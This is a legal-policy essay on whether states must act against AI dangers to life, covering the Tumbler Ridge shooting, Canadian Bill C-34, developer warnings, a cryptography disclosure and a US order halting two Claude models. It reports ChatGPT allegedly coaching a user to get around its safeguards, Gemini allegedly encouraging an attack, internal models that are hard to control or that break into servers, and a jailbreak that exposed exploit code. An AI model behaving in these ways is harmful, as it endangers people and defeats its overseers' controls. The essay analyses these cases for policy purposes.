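OpenAI has moved in that direction. O'Leary wrote that its criteria now account for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, commits the company to notifying the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it at any time.

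O'Leary wrote that the work on the new criteria took place "several months" before her letter, which may have been before the attack. If OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by 10 February, a court would want to know whether anyone had reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old ones.

Canada has not yet adopted a rule, but its government introduced Bill C-34, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), in June. The bill would require chatbot operators to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use to decide whether to alert the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone, and how many alerts they have sent. A company without any criteria could apparently comply by saying so, since the bill's chatbot sections do not require it to notify the police. The government might be able to add that requirement by regulation, because the bill lets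 it prescribe measures for users who express an intention to kill.

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). On 5 December the bill was still in committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

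### Would reporting flood the police?

People write about violence for many reasons, including to create fiction or express anger or fear. Critics of a reporting duty worry that companies afraid of liability would send the police far too many private conversations, making the serious cases harder to find.

Invented figures can illustrate how often reports to the police might be correct. Suppose 10 million people in a country use a chatbot in a year, and ten of them are planning a killing. Automated monitoring flags nine of the ten, along with one in every 10,000 of the other users. That makes about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are planning a killing. If human reviewers then dismiss 95% of the false alarms and report eight of the nine real cases, the police receive about 58 reports, of which about one in seven is correct.

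A national police force could follow up 58 reports a year. But if the monitoring wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the police would receive about 500 false reports alongside the same eight real ones. Nobody outside the companies knows the true error rates. Bill C-34 would make companies disclose figures that could at least show how many reports the police already get.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that even the present bill could expose conversations to police review, because it reads one section as requiring chatbots to refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the RCMP. That reading seems mistaken, since the section requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service and does not mention sending the conversation anywhere. An actual duty to report conversations would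 raise the privacy problem, though. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) says that a Canadian law authorising a search may intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

Reporting a user to the police carries risks even if, as supporters of reporting can point out, some privacy is already lost when OpenAI's staff read flagged conversations. The police can search a home and detain someone, which goes well beyond a company closing an account. People with violent thoughts might also stop talking about them, or move to an open-weight model on their own computer that nobody monitors. These risks are a good reason to limit any duty to report to cases where trained reviewers seriously suspect a particular person, but they do not justify leaving the decision entirely to the company, which has its reputation to consider.

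### Was ChatGPT a source of the danger?

A reporting rule is based on the assumption that the chatbot only revealed the danger. If so, the risk to life in Tumbler Ridge came from a person with access to guns, and switching off ChatGPT in June 2025 would have removed a source of warnings without removing the danger. The ban may have had a similar effect on a small scale, because OpenAI lost track of a user it had thought dangerous enough to exclude.

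The families' complaint about GPT-4o treats the model as part of the danger, and some reporting supports them. In September, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the advice "Just be clever about it." If the court records confirm this, they will show a serious failure of the safeguards, but not necessarily that the model made her more likely to kill. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear.

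Two other suits allege a more central role for the model. On 1 June Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT gave mass shooters tactical guidance (X-Risk Daily's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT provided tactical assistance to mass shooters* (2026)). Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University, had asked ChatGPT which ammunition to use and how to turn off his gun's safety switch, according to Futurism.

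In the other suit, a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Google says Gemini referred the son to a crisis hotline several times (Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*). Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give out a hotline number and then continue the same conversation.

If a chatbot gives tactical answers to someone who has talked about shooting people, the developer can block those answers. Encouragement is harder to filter out and may require retraining the model or ending the conversation. Bill C-34 would require operators to reduce the risk of a chatbot encouraging killings. It would also require the chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a human.

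The operational duty would require a change to the model only if officials knew that the version in use was putting lives at risk. A list of killers who used ChatGPT cannot establish that, because it has hundreds of millions of users and some killers will be among them whatever its effect. Jay Edelson, the families' lawyer, rejects the comparison with searching Google for a gun shop and argues that the chatbot helps plan murders. Conversation logs from several attacks, or OpenAI's own tests of how the model responds to users with violent plans, would be much better evidence of this than the number of cases. A regulator that saw such logs could demand repairs to the safeguards well before anyone could prove that the model had caused a death.

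## Warnings from developers and their staff

OpenAI did not disclose its doubts about Jesse Van Rootselaar. In the autumn of 2026, AI developers and their employees spoke much more openly about the dangers of their own products, and by December no European government could claim it had not been warned about advanced AI. A court would still ask whether officials had learned of a particular danger to life from any of these warnings.

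In *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva*, the warnings came from people who had examined the hazard and could explain what would reduce it. A warning about AI may be weaker because the speaker has no inside evidence, doesn't name a model, or doesn't explain how or when someone could die. It may also never reach an official who can act on it. Even a vague warning can matter, though, if it gives an authority reason to make enquiries that would uncover precise information.

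### Warnings about AI in general

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two essays that autumn. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI could grow faster than people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. It hurt no one, but he worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

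This forecast is fairly precise for a forecast because it names an ability and a period, roughly March to September 2027. But the swarm did not yet exist, and Amodei measured the possible damage in dollars, not lives. An open letter in August came closer to describing a danger to life. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Officials who read both warnings would know of a general problem, which is enough for the framework duty. They would also have a good reason to check in the spring of 2027 whether any model had the ability Amodei described.

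On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause in AI development was infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and better security than "we had at that time", according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

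A claimant might find that admission more useful than the botnet, because the head of a leading developer acknowledged that the company's security and alignment were not yet good enough for its next model. He did not identify the weaknesses, so the admission doesn't establish a danger to anyone, but a regulator could ask him what they were.

Two Anthropic researchers warned in September that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

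Hubinger's two views are consistent. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be just under 0.1% a month, but if today's models are low-risk, most of the danger must come from future models. A government defending itself against a claim about a current model could therefore quote him. It could also point out that METR, in its October review, agreed the risk from Anthropic's models was low, although METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

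Coxon's warning would help a claimant only if he had seen something alarming about a particular model, which officials could find out by asking him. If he knew of a dangerous test result and nobody asked, a claimant could argue that reasonable enquiries would have revealed it. But if he had only a forecast, asking him would have revealed nothing that could trigger the operational duty.

### Warnings about unreleased models

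On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

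These models already exist, unlike Amodei's swarm, and the people worried about them work where they are tested. But the report does not identify the models or explain how they could kill anyone. "Hard to control" could mean that a model ignored an instruction to stop or broke into another company's servers. Officials who read the report would know which two companies to question and roughly what to ask, but they would not yet know of a real and immediate risk to life.

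Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could establish which model had worried staff and what it had done, but a government would learn this only if the evaluators reported to it or published their findings.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for computer attacks and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's most powerful attack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

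The table compares these warnings with the joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in December.

| Who spoke | Which system | What harm | By when | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September | AI in general | Human extinction | No date | The public |
| Hubinger, September | Mainly future models | Human extinction | Within a decade | The public |
| Amodei, September | A future swarm of agents | Takeover of the internet | Six to twelve months | The public |
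| Amodei, November | Frontier models in general | Loss of control, computer attacks, biological weapons | No date | The public and lawmakers |
| Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, November | Unnamed internal models | Unclear | The models already exist | Axios |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on well-protected computer systems | On release | The public |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December | Unnamed internal models | Attacks on cryptography now in use | No immediate threat | The US government, then the public |

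OpenAI's warning about Astra is the only one about a named model. The December statement is more specific about the harm, and it is the only warning in the table that the companies are known to have given to a government before making it public.

### The cryptography disclosure

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not disclose which algorithms are affected, the methods they used or the exact dates.

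*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were advancing much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

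The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but Reuters then reported that all three had. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

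The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that, in their current assessment, the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

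Britain confirmed the discovery a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The prime minister's office also described the risk as serious but not imminent, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

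Outsiders have had to work from hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common types of cryptography. But the experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian's understanding, given in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that anyone who reveals the details risks losing access to further information.

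In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had fully described two attacks on named algorithms, neither of which affected any system in use. The public received almost no detail about the discovery that might threaten people. Withholding such detail is sensible security practice, but it would leave a claimant with very little evidence. That lack of evidence would be a good reason for a court to shift the burden of proof to a government that had received the details.

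### Could weak encryption cost lives?

The claimant's position would be strongest on knowledge. The British state knew by 3 December at the latest that the discovery was valid. A Convention state that had not received a classified briefing would have known from the public warnings that something was wrong, but not which systems to worry about.

A risk to life would be harder to prove. Paoletto points out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects cars and a city's electrical grid as well as bank logins and private messages. Before accepting a software update, many devices check a digital signature to confirm that the update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker who could forge the signature might be able to install software that disabled hospital equipment or cut off power. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses would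 make this possible.

A hostile government could also read secret messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. Messages that revealed an informant's identity or an exiled dissident's address could lead to murder. Whitehouse expected any exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", which is much more reassuring for bank customers than for people a foreign intelligence service wants to find. Someone at risk of being found could try to rely on *Mahmut Kaya*, where the Court found that a doctor's circumstances put him at particular risk.

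Two governments have confirmed that the mathematical weakness is real. It is less certain that anyone can use it, because the companies thought only that they could plausibly break encryption. An attack that needs enormous computing power might be possible for only a few states, so the danger to a dissident is easier to prove than the danger to an ordinary hospital patient.

On the public evidence, the claim would fail because the risk is not immediate. The American agencies denied only an "immediate and widespread" threat, which does not rule out an immediate threat to a few people. Whitehouse's denial was broader. None of these officials was applying the legal test, though. In *Öneryıldız*, the Court also considered whether the danger was growing. This danger could grow as more companies and governments obtain models that can find the same weaknesses, or shrink as systems adopt the new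 standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

The warning would also be hard to use in a claim about a frontier AI system, because switching off the models that found the weaknesses would not fix the weaknesses. The models would be dangerous if someone stole them or used them after release to develop an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards against that use. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography would protect people from all attackers, including those without access to these models.

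A claimant could therefore ask why the government was not replacing the cryptography faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, and critical ones sooner. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority British systems, although Whitehouse insisted that its deadlines "aren't optional". The government could answer that replacing cryptography takes longer in hospitals and power stations than at a software company. A court would probably accept this if officials had reconsidered the deadline after learning of the discovery and had reasons for keeping it.

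Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the guidance accompanying the NSA's warning was mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. A European state could have good reasons to secure such networks first. But if it rushed to protect its own secrets and never checked which hospital systems were vulnerable, it would struggle to argue that it had not understood the danger.

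### Do companies exaggerate?

Developers can benefit commercially from alarming claims about their models. Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January as partly a "positioning statement". When a company announces that its model found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, it also tells investors how capable the model is, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. The two companies might also have a political motive, since strict rules could burden smaller competitors more than them. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of hype and of shaping regulation to suit itself (regulatory capture).

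One reason to trust developers' warnings is that people rarely make damaging statements about themselves unless they believe them. Lawyers have long treated a statement against the speaker's interest as more reliable than a self-serving one, and a developer that admits its product is dangerous invites regulation and lawsuits. But each warning needs to be checked to see whether it went against the speaker's interest. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his call for one is weak evidence of this kind. Anthropic's training delay is better evidence because the company accepted it alone, in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

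Companies can also have reasons to play down a danger. A developer about to sell shares needs to reassure governments as well as impress investors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that Amodei seems to think the risks can become very small without much international coordination. Lifland believes that reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

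In the cryptography case, a court would not have to rely on the companies' claim that the weaknesses exist, because the British government has confirmed it. The disclosure may also harm the companies, because the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on this kind of research, according to the Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The restrictions could include security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right for the agency to see important findings first.

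The companies' assurance that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat deserves more suspicion. It suits them to say so, and the American agencies reached their assessment "in consultation with" them. A European government that relied on the agencies' assessment in court should be able to show that someone independent had examined it. Whitehouse's confirmation that the discovery is valid does not show whether the NCSC had separately worked out how soon anyone could use it.

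### May a government wait for proof?

*Kurt* requires the authorities to assess a risk for themselves, so a government cannot ignore a warning just because it is unproven. But no state could investigate every alarming statement about AI. How much a government must do probably depends on how specific the warning is, how serious the harm would be, and how easily officials could check the claim.

Officials could not test Amodei's forecast by examining a system, because the swarm he described did not exist. They could, however, follow up the Axios report by asking Anthropic and OpenAI which models had been hard to contain, what those models had done and what they could reach from inside the company. The British government has refused to legislate for frontier AI, so it would depend on the companies' cooperation. If the companies refused to answer, officials would still not know of a particular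 danger, but someone could complain under the framework duty that the government had no power to demand answers.

Experts can test the cryptography claim, but doing so can be difficult. If an attack runs in a few hours, they can run the code to see whether it recovers the secret key. If the discovery is a mathematical shortcut that reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves it beyond ordinary computers, specialists have to check the reasoning and estimate how much computation the attack would take. Involving more people also makes a leak more likely. The companies defend their own research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

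Officials do not need a complete test before they start protecting people. The post-quantum standards are the right replacement whichever of the older algorithms turns out to be weak. A claimant could compare adopting them with the precaution required in *Kotilainen*, but replacing cryptography throughout a health service is expensive and could itself disrupt care. A government could reasonably wait for better evidence before ordering hospitals to replace equipment early, but it would have a much weaker excuse for not listing the equipment that depends on the old algorithms.

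The US government seems to have intervened before anyone had demonstrated a working attack. VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He says it is not entirely clear why officials keep this scrutiny secret. A European state that did the same might well protect lives, but if it failed and somebody died, the family would find it very hard to learn what officials had known.

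## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two frontier models that were already in use, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless the company first obtained a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

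The department had formally imposed only a licence requirement, but in practice this was a halting order, meaning a binding state order to stop the release or use of a named model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

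The two products, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public, with filters meant to stop people from using it in computer attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, to help them defend their own systems.

### The report from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model then pointed out several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials on the day of the order. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. According to people close to the matter, agencies within the Commerce Department had tested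 Fable and approved it days before its release.

Anthropic considered the discovery minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried could also write the same demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a class of behaviours. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

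*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Anthropic's account with a very different one from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked the department whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem and which technical evaluations the order was based on.

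The government did not publish its evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's tests also make its account of the flaw more convincing, but Anthropic ran them itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained from the model. Someone who kept trying might have obtained more.

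### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

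Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though the department had just treated the old ones as inadequate.

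Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Another law firm's analysis, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), points out that he set no criteria for doing so.

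### Is using a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and are not published. The government had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that this letter had not needed review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

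Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that there was a factual basis for fearing this, but they find no precedent for using the second power to restrict every foreigner in every country.

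It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein explains that the weights fit export law best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the fault. The model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the filters did not work, which was in dispute.

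That leaves remote access to the model. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still finds the legal basis plausible. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

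If an older law clearly gave a European government the power to act, the government could not defend itself under Article 2 by saying that no law mentioned AI. But the *Osman* test requires only steps within the authorities' powers, and the Finnish police in *Kotilainen* had clear authority to take the gun. A court would probably not fault officials for declining to interpret an export law broadly enough to cover a chatbot.

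### How the United States reviews new models now

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their ability to carry out computer attacks. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

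The treatment of Anthropic gave other developers good reason to doubt that the review was voluntary. OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to stagger the release. Lutnick then called Sam Altman to advise against even a limited launch until other agencies had approved it, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. OpenAI offered the model to a small group from 26 June, and Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public the next day. OpenAI had agreed to the delay but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

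Limiting outside access to Sol could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began two days after the public launch, because the agents responsible came from OpenAI's own tests. The review framework that the White House finalised in August addresses part of this problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that while the government reviews a model, the developer would have to restrict its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it.

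The framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Excluding open-weight models is a serious gap if the aim is to protect life.

The White House showed the framework to selected companies but had still not published it by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. Kessler had told Congress that developers who avoid the voluntary route know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". VandeHei said in December that the administration had already rejected or pulled back several models. So the review is voluntary in law, but a developer that refuses it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.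 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues persuasively that this amounts to licensing.

### Would the same facts show a risk to life?

Lutnick said he feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. He did not have to show that anyone might die. Suppose instead that officials in a Convention state had received Amazon's report and done nothing, and that a patient later died after an attacker used Fable 5 against a hospital.

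Knowledge would be the easy part of the claim to prove, because the officials would have had a written report about a named version, and in the American case the same department had also tested the model. It also would not matter that the officials could not have named the victim in advance.

The link to a death is much weaker. Amazon's researchers got Fable to find software flaws, and most software flaws cannot cause a death. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, but the public evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave Fable users much less ability than that. If it had given every user that ability, a court might accept that hospitals and their patients were in danger.

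If an attacker could get the same help from other models, such as Haiku 4.5, Fable added very little to the danger, and switching it off would have reduced that danger very little. Even the lenient "real prospect" test from *Kotilainen* would be hard to meet when the attacker had several substitutes. However, this reasoning would let every developer excuse its own model by pointing to the others. A claimant could answer that the state should have required all of them to fix the same weakness, but that would be a complaint about the framework.

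Whether the risk was immediate depends partly on who knew the technique. Nothing published suggests anyone outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew it before the order. On the strict reading in *Hasani*, a court would want some sign that an attacker had learned of it or was preparing to use it. On Lord Dyson's "present and continuing" reading, it might be enough that the model was online and the flaw was unfixed, provided the flaw was dangerous.

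Courts may soon have a better way to assess such findings. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which would score four things:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it.

The first two would help a judge decide whether a risk was real, and the others are more relevant to whether it was immediate. Amazon's finding would apparently score low on added ability. Even a high score on all four would not establish a risk to life, because the scale does not measure who would be hurt.

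Officials had less information on 12 June than Anthropic published on 30 June, and a court would have to judge them without hindsight. A short suspension while testers checked the report might have been a defensible precaution, even if Article 2 did not require it. On the published facts, a Convention state would probably have complied with Article 2 if it had asked Anthropic to improve the filter and left Fable running.

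### What a sudden shutdown costs

Anthropic took Fable offline within hours, although by its own account the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. A government that had the power to stop a hosted model, and knew that it endangered lives, would therefore find it hard to claim that a shutdown was technically impossible. The shutdown was quick because Anthropic controlled access to the model and because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The same letter would have had no effect on copies of published weights.

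Customers got no warning. Legion said that losing access had significantly affected its business, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Some of the lost uses were protective. Many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and Trump's executive order encourages agencies to help rural hospitals get access to such models. A halting order could put patients at risk if a hospital loses a tool that would have found a vulnerability in its network. A better order would have exempted these defenders from the start. Lutnick exempted some of them after two weeks, and the organisations that then regained access to Mythos were American.

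Anthropic also had no hearing. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter lifting the controls does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal if Lutnick imposes them again. An emergency can justify acting first, but not withholding the reasons afterwards, and a hearing within a few days would have added little risk. Two days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

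There were grounds to suspect favouritism in the order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that his department had been right to throw Anthropic out. OpenAI's existing models stayed online, although they had shown comparable abilities.

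On the other hand, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model with similar abilities while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its filter. That suggests the security concern was at least partly genuine, but nobody outside the government can rule out a grudge without seeing the evidence. The Strasbourg court accepted in *Osman* that the police had to respect the presumption of innocence even while protecting a family, and it would be unlikely to read Article 2 as allowing a government to shut down a company's product on secret grounds.

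### Why a European state could not copy the order

The Commerce Department had legal authority over the people who controlled the models. A European government has no such authority over an American developer's servers, but depending on its laws, it might be able to forbid Anthropic to offer Fable within its territory. Anthropic could probably comply without shutting Fable down worldwide, because a website can estimate a visitor's location much more easily than it can check their nationality.

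Such a ban would do little to protect the hypothetical hospital patient. Some local users would disguise their location, and an attacker on another continent could keep using the model against European hospitals. The most effective remedy, a better filter or a full shutdown, would still depend on the developer or the US government. A European court could expect officials to press both of them for it and to warn hospitals in the meantime, but it could not hold the state responsible for failing to shut down a model run from another country.

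The June order also left European governments with less control over their own defences. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models and now had to assess the effects of losing them. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

European officials may also struggle to learn about the next dangerous model. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic to help test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios reports that nobody outside the process knows whether foreign governments can qualify for early access under the August framework. If they can't, European regulators may not be able to examine a new American model until the day their own public can use it.

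## What a state could be required to do

A European government cannot switch off a model that runs on servers in the United States, but it can question the developer, test the model or warn a hospital. Article 2 does not require these steps to succeed, and the Court usually lets the state choose between them. In *Budayeva*, the Court said that a state may still meet its duty by other means if it has not taken a particular measure, even one its own law provides for.

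A claimant would therefore rarely win by arguing that a government should have shut a model down. They would have a better chance by showing that officials did nothing at all, as in Tyrnauz, or neglected a cheap measure that would probably have helped, as in Istanbul.

### Eight measures, from mildest to strongest

| Measure | Evidence that would justify it | Would it reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|
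| Demand information from the developer | A credible warning, even a vague one | Not directly, but officials learn which other step they need |
| Test the model | Developer's results that are missing, out of date or disputed | Not directly |
| Warn the public or likely victims | A danger that people can do something about | Yes, if they can act on the warning |
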